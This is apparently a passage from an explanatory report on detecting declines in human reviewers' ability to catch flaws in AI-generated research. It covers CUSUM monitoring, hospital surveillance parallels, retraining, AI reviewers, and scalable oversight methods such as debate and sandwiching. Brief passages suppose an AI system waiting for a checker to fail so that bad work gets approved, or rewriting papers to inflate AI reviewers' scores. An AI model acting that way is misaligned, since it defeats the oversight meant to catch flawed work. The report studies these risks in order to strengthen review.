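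A smaller decline is much harder to detect. Detecting a fall to 70 percent requires about 109 planted flaws, or 22 months, during which 65 real flaws escape instead of the 44 that would escape without a decline. The smaller decline therefore lets through about 22 extra flaws before the test ends, compared with 12 for the larger one, because it continues for much longer.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the company knows the old hit rate exactly and that the fall happens just as a test begins. If the company has to estimate the old rate from an earlier test of the same size, each test needs about 64 planted flaws. If the fall happens halfway through a test, that test includes months from before and after the fall and has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The company would then probably find out at the end of the next test, about nine months after the fall.

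### A running total

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, updates a score after every planted flaw, so there is no need to wait for the end of a test. Medical researchers use the method to monitor surgeons. *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons* compares updating each surgeon's chart after every procedure with a single annual assessment. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011) favour cumulative monitoring over annual checks when the events being tracked are rare.

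For the reviewer, the rules are:

- Start at zero.
- Add 0.69 for each planted flaw that the reviewer misses.
- Subtract 0.29 for each one they find, but never go below zero.
- Raise an alarm when the score reaches 3.

The points reflect how strongly each result suggests a decline. A reviewer whose hit rate has fallen from 80 to 60 percent misses 40 percent of flaws, twice the old rate, so a miss scores the natural logarithm of 2, which is 0.69. A find is only three-quarters as likely as before, so it scores the logarithm of 0.75, which is −0.29. The article *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the same formula for surgical outcomes.

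If the reviewer misses two flaws, finds one and then misses three more, the score rises from 0 to 0.69 and 1.39, falls to 1.10, and then rises to 1.79, 2.48 and 3.18, which sets off the alarm.

Stopping the score at zero prevents a good record from hiding a later decline. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, simulated surgeons whose patients normally had a 10 percent risk of death but who lost six in a row shortly before their hundredth patient. At the hundredth patient, the CUSUM was past its alarm level in every simulation, while a chart that let surgeons build up credit for good results was past its limit in only 32 percent.

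A common approximation gives an average delay of about 20 planted flaws after the reviewer's skill falls, and a false alarm about every 175 planted flaws if it doesn't fall. Both figures are too low because the approximation treats the score as stopping exactly at 3, but a miss usually carries it past 3. *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*, by Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues, recommends exact calculations over approximate ones. For this case, an exact calculation gives an average delay of about 23 planted flaws and a false alarm about every 275, or once in four and a half years.

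| Hit rate falls from 80% to | Method | Planted flaws | Months | Real flaws that escape | Escapes at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Fixed test | 29 | 5.8 | 23 | 12 |
| 60% | CUSUM | 23 on average | 4.6 | 18 | 9 |
| 70% | Fixed test | 109 | 21.8 | 65 | 44 |
| 70% | CUSUM | 53 on average | 10.6 | 32 | 21 |

The table makes the CUSUM look slightly better than it is, because the CUSUM raises false alarms about twice as often as the fixed test repeated back to back. Raising the alarm level to about 3.7 would remove this difference and lengthen the CUSUM's average delay to 30 planted flaws. The fixed test would still take longer, about 37 on average, because one test in five misses the decline and the company has to run another. Reynolds and Stoumbos, who proposed this form of CUSUM in 1999, also found that it detects changes substantially faster than charts that group results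 into samples.

The method is still slow to detect small changes. When Steiner and Woodall raised the simulated death rate from 10 to 12.5 percent, only 12 percent of the charts were past the alarm level after 100 more patients. Designing the chart for that smaller change increased the figure to just 15 percent.

The company must also decide in advance what size of decline to look for and what hit rate counts as normal. Gomon, Putter and colleagues (*CGR-CUSUM*, 2022) warn that wrong settings can cause false alarms. If an earlier test had put the reviewer's hit rate at 80 percent when it had always been 75, false alarms would come about once every 100 planted flaws instead of once every 275.

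### Planting more flaws

The number of extra real flaws that escape before the alarm depends on how many real flaws arrive for each planted one:

extra escapes = planted flaws until the alarm × real flaws per planted flaw × fall in hit rate

In the example, this is 23 × 2 × 0.2, or about 9. Planting ten flaws a month instead of five would halve it.

To limit the extra missed errors to one, the company would have to create and plant about 46 flaws a month. Reviewing them at an hour each would take nearly a third of a full-time reviewer's month. The reviewer could also catch a larger share of flaws because flaws would be so common in their work (the prevalence effect).

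The same number of planted flaws protects much better where serious real flaws are rare. If only one serious flaw arrived every two months, reviewers would miss about one before the CUSUM raised the alarm.

### Slow declines

Skill may fade gradually. Suppose the reviewer's hit rate falls by two percentage points a month, from 80 to 60 percent over ten months. The CUSUM tends to climb only once the hit rate is below about 71 percent, so it mostly drifts back towards zero for the first four or five months. By a rough calculation, the alarm would come about nine months after the decline began. By then the reviewer would have missed about 26 real flaws, compared with 18 if the hit rate had stayed at 80 percent. Those 8 extra misses are close to the 9 after a sudden fall, because a slow decline adds few misses in its early months.

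In English hospitals, deaths rose gradually before monitoring raised an alert, although part of the rise may be an illusion. Since 2007, Imperial College London has used separate CUSUM charts for 122 diagnoses and procedures to look for unusually high death rates. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018) studied 172 of the resulting alerts in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*. In the year before an alert, average monthly deaths in the affected group of patients rose from 2.42 to 3.77, while the expected number stayed close to 1.9. But a chart raises an alert only after a run of bad results, so even alerts caused by chance would tend to follow an apparent decline.

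### One reviewer or a whole team

If ten reviewers each see five planted flaws a month, the company can put all 50 results into one CUSUM. With the alarm level raised to about 5.2, there would still be only one false alarm every four and a half years. If all ten reviewers went from catching 80 percent of planted flaws to 60 percent at the same time, perhaps after the company introduced a new checker, the alarm would sound after about 44 planted flaws, which is less than a month.

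The combined score would be almost useless for detecting a decline in only one reviewer. The team's hit rate would fall from 80 to 78 percent, and a fixed test would need more than 2,500 planted flaws to detect that drop, which would take over four years. The company should therefore keep individual scores as well.

But ten individual charts produce ten times as many false alarms as one, or about one every five and a half months. Cecil and colleagues had the same problem on a much larger scale, with about 135 hospital organisations and 122 charts for each. Although each chart had only a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm in a year, they estimated that chance could explain up to 49 of the 255 alerts over about three years. To limit false alarms to one a year across 20 reviewers, the company would have to raise each person's alarm level to about 4.4. Detecting a fall to 60 percent would then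 take about 36 planted flaws, or seven months.

### When a good checker delays the damage

The counts so far assume that the reviewer is the only safeguard. If an AI checker independently finds 90 percent of flaws, a fall in the reviewer's hit rate from 80 to 60 percent raises the number of escaped flaws only from 0.2 to 0.4 a month. This gives the company more time to notice the decline, provided it tests the reviewer without the checker. If the checker fails before the company notices the decline, four real flaws will escape each month instead of two.

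Gan and Gan's simulated organisations, which choose how much practice to pay for, show how large such a jump could become. Each bears the full cost of its undetected errors, and they differ only in how good their checker is. The simulation starts after a long period in which the checker has worked, and then the checker fails:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | After 1 period | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
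|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model rather than from measured failure rates, and a period in the model has no set length, so the figures can't show how many months a real company would need to recover. If ten serious errors arrived each period, the organisation with the best checker would let through almost none while the checker worked and about eight in the first period after it failed. For the organisation with the weakest checker, the number would rise from one or two to two or three.

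Choosing the best checker is still reasonable if the only aim is to reduce the total cost of errors and training. Averaged over long simulated histories, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. During checker failures, however, it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent. The long-run averages assume that errors are no more common when the checker is down. But a change to the AI system could break the checker and introduce new flaws at the same time, and an AI system trying to get bad work approved could wait for the checker to fail.

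An organisation can instead require a minimum level of unaided detection at all times. In the simulation, a minimum of 50 percent does not raise the combined cost of training and errors with the two weaker checkers, because organisations using them already keep enough skill. With the best checker, it raises that cost by about 15 percent.

### Allowing time for retraining

Training takes time to work, and skill may keep fading in the meantime. Gan and Gan illustrate this with a team that needs a skill level of 1, loses 10 percent of its skill each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after it starts. If the team starts at exactly 1, it falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73 before the training takes effect. To stay above 1 throughout, it has to start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372. In general:

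starting skill = required skill ÷ (share of skill kept each period)^(L − 1)

where L is the number of periods before training takes effect.

A company must therefore set the level at which it acts above the minimum it can accept. On Gan and Gan's scale, which is based on the square of the sensitivity index, a company that needs a reviewer to find at least 60 percent of flaws would have to start retraining them while they still found about 71 percent.

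Noticing the decline also takes time. If the alarm came four periods after the reviewer began to lose skill, and training took another four to work, the reviewer would have to start at 1 ÷ 0.9⁷, or 2.09, times the minimum to avoid falling below it. That is a hit rate of about 85 percent, and the reviewer started at 80. The reviewer would therefore fall below the minimum before training took effect, even if the alarm worked as expected and the company responded immediately.

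The loss rate and the training time are invented, so a company would have to measure its own. The margin can be smaller if reviewers keep practising while they wait, or if they already have training scheduled. Regular unaided practice may therefore be more useful than a plan to retrain people after an alarm.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm indicates that a reviewer has been finding fewer planted flaws, but not why. The company should investigate whether the reviewer has lost skill, started to hurry or been given harder flaws, and protect the research in the meantime.

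Investigating a decline can easily take longer than detecting it. In *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018) found that hospitals received a letter a median of 15 weeks after their death rate crossed the alarm level. The regulator's cases then took a median of 23 weeks to close. If the company waited 15 weeks before acting, reviewers would miss about 14 more real flaws.

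Several temporary measures can reduce this number. The table shows what each would do in the invented case, while the reviewer's hit rate remains at 60 percent:

| Response | Real flaws that escape each month | Sound experiments wrongly flagged each month |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 4 or 5 |
| Ask the reviewer to flag more readily | 1 or 2 | 18 |
| Add a second reviewer who finds 80% | about 1 | 9 |
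| Delay all approvals | 0 | none until reviews resume |

Having reviewers flag more readily is the quickest change to arrange. Gan and Gan calculate that if their middle organisation accepted a false-alarm rate of 20 percent instead of 5, it would detect 78.9 percent of errors without its checker, up from 50.0 percent. But somebody competent has to examine the extra flags, or the reviewer will block more good work.

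A second reviewer would help most if they missed different flaws from the first. The table assumes that the two reviewers' misses are unrelated. If the second reviewer missed only flaws that the first also missed, two flaws would escape each month instead of about one. The company should also check that the second reviewer's skill has not declined for the same reason as the first's.

Delaying approvals gives complete protection only while the delay lasts, and it also holds up sound experiments. It makes the most sense for results that would be hard to undo, such as one that determines how the company trains its next model. A second review is probably enough for the rest.

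None of these measures fixes what the reviewer has already approved. By the time of the average alarm, they would have approved about 410 experiments since their skill declined, of which about 18 were flawed. A second person with an 80 percent hit rate could find 15 of those by reviewing everything again, but this would take nearly three months of full-time work. The company could start with the results that other people or AI agents have already used. The last time the CUSUM was at zero roughly indicates how far back to look, although the decline may have started earlier.

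A small sample would reveal little about whether the reviewer's skill had declined. English hospitals typically re-examined the records of 24 patients after an alert. A random sample of 24 of the reviewer's approvals would contain, on average, only about one flawed approval if their skill had declined, and about half as many if it had not.

The hospital investigations found care that could be improved in 69 percent of the cases the regulator pursued. In 25 percent, the hospital thought failings might have affected patients. This suggests many alarms led to useful discoveries, but the study did not examine hospitals without alarms, where a similar search might also have found problems.

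An improvement after an alarm can also be misleading. In the three months after an alert, average monthly deaths fell from 3.77 to 2.49, although most hospitals had probably not yet received their letter. Some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves, and Cecil and colleagues also point to regression to the mean. A reviewer's score could likewise recover after retraining through regression to the mean, so the company should judge the training on new planted flaws and leave out the results that set off the alarm.

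It can also restart the CUSUM at 1.5, halfway to the alarm, instead of at zero. Saccucci and colleagues recommend this head start after a corrective action. If retraining failed and the reviewer still found only 60 percent of flaws, the next alarm would come after about 15 planted flaws on average instead of 23. If retraining worked, the average number of planted flaws before a false alarm would fall only slightly, from about 275 to 250.

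## What if AI work, or AI reviewers, outrun the people being tested?

When AI systems start to make flaws that are harder to find, a reviewer's hit rate can fall and set off an alarm even though the reviewer is as skilled as ever. AI reviewers can take over some of the checking, but they also miss many flaws, and they agree with one another more than human reviewers do. The problem is worst when no expert can tell whether a piece of research is sound, because then nobody can score the reviewers' answers.

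### Weaker reviewers or harder work

Suppose that a company's reviewers found 74 of 100 planted flaws last year and 59 of 100 this year. The company updates its planted flaws to match the mistakes its AI systems have recently made. Two different changes could explain the fall:

| | Easy flaws found | Medium flaws found | Hard flaws found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 45 of 50 (90%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 74 |
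| This year, if the reviewers are worse | 39 of 50 (78%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 59 |
| This year, if the flaws are harder | 18 of 20 (90%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 59 |

Reviewers whose skill has declined find a smaller share of the flaws at every grade of difficulty, whereas harder work leaves those shares unchanged but makes more of the flaws hard. The 100 flaws a year in this example are barely enough to distinguish the two, because the average fall across the three grades is only slightly more than twice its standard error.

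The company should grade each flaw's difficulty by how many people in a fixed group of experienced reviewers found it in a trial, not by how obvious it looks, so that the grades mean the same thing every year. Zubeldia and colleagues warn that errors of different types may not be equally hard to find even when they are equally severe.

Work can also become harder because there is more of it. A reviewer who has to judge twice as many experiments a week may miss flaws they would find in a test with a generous time limit. The company could give half the test at the old pace and half at the current one. If reviewers do well at the old pace and badly at the current one, they need more time rather than retraining.

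### Why harder work may matter more

Practice may restore a reviewer's faded skill, and colleagues who have kept theirs can cover in the meantime. But AI work that gets harder to evaluate affects all reviewers at once, including the experts who mark the tests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect this to happen in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend (*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, 2026).

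Reviewers' hit rate can fall even when their skill does not. One reason is that developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors and reviewers find 60. If training removes 50 of those 60 but only 5 of the other 40, reviewers with the same skill will find 10 of the remaining 45, and their hit rate will fall from 60 to 22 percent. They will miss 35 errors instead of 40, so a lower hit rate does not always mean more harm. But a company that sees so few errors may decide to give the AI system more work and check it less.

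AI systems may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI researcher that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being evaluated. Later systems may rely on arguments that no person can follow. These are predictions, though, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are relatively easy to catch.

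Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that AI could produce more work than reviewers can handle long before it produces work that experts can't understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. Fewer comments could also mean better code, so this is only indirect evidence of weaker review.

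Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand the work they are responsible for. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and question the team, who would have to answer without AI help. If they failed, the company would halt any release that depended on the work until they could explain it. If a quarter of all projects would fail, auditing 17 at random would give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in 20 would fail, it would take 90 audits. These audits don't require planted flaws, but they also don't measure whether the team can detect flaws. A team could explain every step of the leaky classifier experiment without noticing that the training and test data overlap.

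### The case for relying on AI reviewers

If AI work outruns its human reviewers, a company might stop testing them and rely on AI reviewers instead. The best AI reviewers in Zubeldia and colleagues' benchmark found 71 percent of the planted errors in astrophysics and 81 percent in machine learning, while the BMJ's reviewers found about 30 percent of major errors. A company can run an AI reviewer on every experiment, and next year's version will probably be better. The AI conference AAAI-26 supplied AI reviews alongside human ones. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that survey participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

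The AI reviewers' results can't be compared directly with those from the BMJ trial. The BMJ reviewers judged clinical trials more than twenty years ago, and the errors were mostly faults of design rather than inconsistencies in the text. Several of the AI reviewers had detailed instructions that indicated roughly what to look for, because the instructions came from Skepthical, which has a separate module for each of the benchmark's four classes of error. The BMJ trial included no sound papers, so nobody can calculate its reviewers' false-alarm rate. A fair comparison would give current AI researchers and AI reviewers the same experiments, instructions and tools, and count false alarms for both.

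### What AI reviewers miss

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested AI auditors on short Python functions written by an AI model. A computer checked the functions with two sets of tests, only one of which the auditor could see. The main auditor, a model from a different company, read 110 functions that had passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. In eight readings of each, it caught 30.0 percent of them. It also flagged 16.0 percent of 150 correct functions, which gives a sensitivity index of only about 0.47.

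More readings caught more flaws but also produced more false alarms. One reading caught 10.7 percent of the flawed functions. Adding 12 readings by two other models to the original eight raised the share caught to 48.2 percent, but the false-alarm rate rose to 36.0 percent, so the sensitivity index fell to about 0.3.

These flaws were harder to find than most, because every function had already passed the visible tests. All three models missed 57 of them. For 44 of those 57, two AI raters judged that the task description never specified the behaviour that the hidden tests required, so human reviewers may have found them impossible to catch too.

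The auditor did much better on false results. In another of Dong's studies, 25 reports contained a fabricated number that also appeared in the results file and the log. A source-tracing program checked whether each number in a report matched the file it came from. It caught all 49 reports whose files disagreed, but none of these 25. The AI auditor flagged 23 of the 25, 21 of them for a sound reason. It usually worked out the correct value from the code. In one case, it calculated that a quantity should be 1 where the report gave 1,000.

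The programs were small enough for the auditor to work through by hand. In a third study, the auditor checked data tables of 120 rows and caught none of the 20 tables that contained duplicated rows. Duplicated rows resemble the shared conversations in the classifier example, which a reviewer can find only by comparing many rows.

### AI reviewers that agree too much

If a company uses several AI reviewers, they may all miss the same flaws. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* describes a test of AI reviewers on 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Their scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. Their written reviews were most alike in the parts listing weaknesses and questions.

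The AI reviewers also gave papers higher scores after another AI model rewrote them without adding any experiments. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents. An AI system that learned to raise its scores this way could get weak research approved.

Supporters of AI review can reply that agreement is good if the reviewers are right, and that people are not very reliable either, since two NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of papers. The position paper answers that human errors vary from person to person and partly cancel out when a conference combines several reviews, while AI models trained on similar data tend to repeat the same errors. It also reports that human scores predicted acceptance better than AI scores. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score was higher for the accepted paper about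 82 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the average AI score. This is only weak evidence that the human reviewers were right, because the people who decide on acceptance read the human reviews.

AI reviewers will probably improve, but that does not justify relying on the current ones. A company can find out whether its own reviewers still add anything by giving the same flawed experiments to them and to all of its AI checkers. If all the checkers miss the same 30 flaws and people find 10 of those, human skill is worth maintaining, even if the checkers find far more flaws overall. If people find none of the flaws that the checkers miss in several large tests, the company has good evidence that human review adds little for those kinds of flaw. It would still need people who could write and mark the tests for its AI checkers.

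### When nobody can write the answer key

A company must know that an experiment is sound before planting a flaw in it, and must trust a panel before scoring reviewers against it. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One is deciding whether the combined evidence shows that a new AI system is safe. Ten papers might each suggest that it is, but all rest on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong. A panel that believed the theory would approve the system and mark down a reviewer who objected.

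Scoring reviewers by how often they agree with a panel can rank a less accurate reviewer above a more accurate one. If the panel judges 80 percent of experiments correctly, a reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the panel's, would agree with it on only 74 percent. A reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time but makes exactly the same mistakes as the panel would get a perfect score.

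Answer keys can be wrong even in simple cases. In Dong's study of false results, the AI auditor flagged 12 of the 74 reports that were supposed to be clean. On closer reading, 8 of these objections were correct, because whoever built the test had accidentally introduced real defects.

Tests of AI researchers face the same difficulty. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten problems that benchmarks or automated tools can score and warns that its results may not apply to open-ended research.

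Specialists can sometimes rule out a wrong answer without knowing the right one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial verdicts, and a company could estimate its reviewers' accuracy the same way. Suppose a result has four possible explanations, and a specialist rules out one of the three false ones at random. A reviewer who chooses a false explanation has a one in three chance of choosing the one the specialist ruled out. If reviewers choose the ruled-out explanation in 10 percent of cases, they are wrong in about 30 percent. The estimate still depends on the specialist being right about the explanation they rule out.

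### What a company can still score

Independent reruns can settle whether a result is repeatable. Wang and colleagues write the result of a rerun as:

Y = μ + D + ε

Here μ is the average result of running the experiment as specified, D is the shift caused by departing from the specification, and ε is chance variation. More runs average out ε but leave D unchanged, so rerunning the leaky classifier's code would never expose the leak. Having somebody write new code from the description is better, because they may not repeat the mistake.

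A computer can check a formal proof that no expert could follow, as long as people understand the theorem itself. For claims that nobody can prove formally, a person might verify an AI system's answer through a series of small checks. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are 50 and 10 percent, a false claim passes one check at most 60 percent of the time, and all of ten independent checks at most about 0.6 percent of the time. A company can measure the person's error rate with an ordinary test, because each small check can have a known answer even if nobody could judge the whole claim.

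For other questions, reviewers can estimate how likely a result is to hold up, and the company can score those estimates when later work confirms or refutes the result. But this may take years, and the company may never learn the truth about work it rejected. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that waiting is dangerous in safety research, because a company might deploy a harmful AI system before anyone discovers the mistake.

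### Sandwiching

Researchers can also study how well people judge work beyond their own expertise, as long as somebody else can still grade it. In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts use an AI system for a task they could not do alone, and researchers compare the result with what experts achieve (*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, 2026). The name refers to the AI system's ability, which lies between that of the non-experts and the experts.

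Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues tried a version of it in 2022. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that people who consulted an AI model did better than people alone or the model alone on an exam covering many subjects and a reading test. That paper's own two studies used subjects where people were unlikely to know anything the model did not. The extra forms of help tested in those studies gave people no overall advantage.

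A newer approach has two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this in experiments with a total of 507 non-experts. Accuracy on questions about little-known technologies rose from 41.3 percent before a debate to 57.6 percent afterwards. With a single AI adviser, which argued for either the right or the wrong answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

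The benefit of debate may be smaller than it looks. The debate group started with a lower score, and guessing would be right half the time. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, small enough that chance could explain the difference between their final scores. Debate also gave mixed results when weaker AI models judged. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

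Oversight may also work less well as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier study by Engels and colleagues that simulated oversight with four games. Debate did best, but success rates in all four games fell as the supervised system became stronger.

A company could run a sandwiching test, in which reviewers use their AI checker to judge experiments from a field outside their speciality, and specialists in that field mark the verdicts. This would show how much the checker helps people judge work they don't fully understand, but not whether it would help as much with work that the specialists don't understand either. The specialists' marks would also become unreliable if their skill declined along with the reviewers'.

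### Flaws that nobody thought to include

Even with a perfect answer key, a test measures only whether reviewers detect the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to include. Dong's own research contains an example. Claude designed and ran the studies under Dong's direction, and a model from another company reviewed them. In one study, the AI auditors read the wrong program 384 times because of a data lookup error. The automated checks didn't catch this because they tested whether the code was the same under every condition, and the same wrong program appeared each time.

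The AI reviewer also missed the mistake. Claude eventually found it while reading the results for another purpose, when it noticed that a program gave exactly the answer its hidden tests were supposed to reject. A company could give its reviewers time for this sort of open-ended reading and add each new kind of flaw they find to the next test. But the test would include that kind of flaw only after somebody had found a real example.
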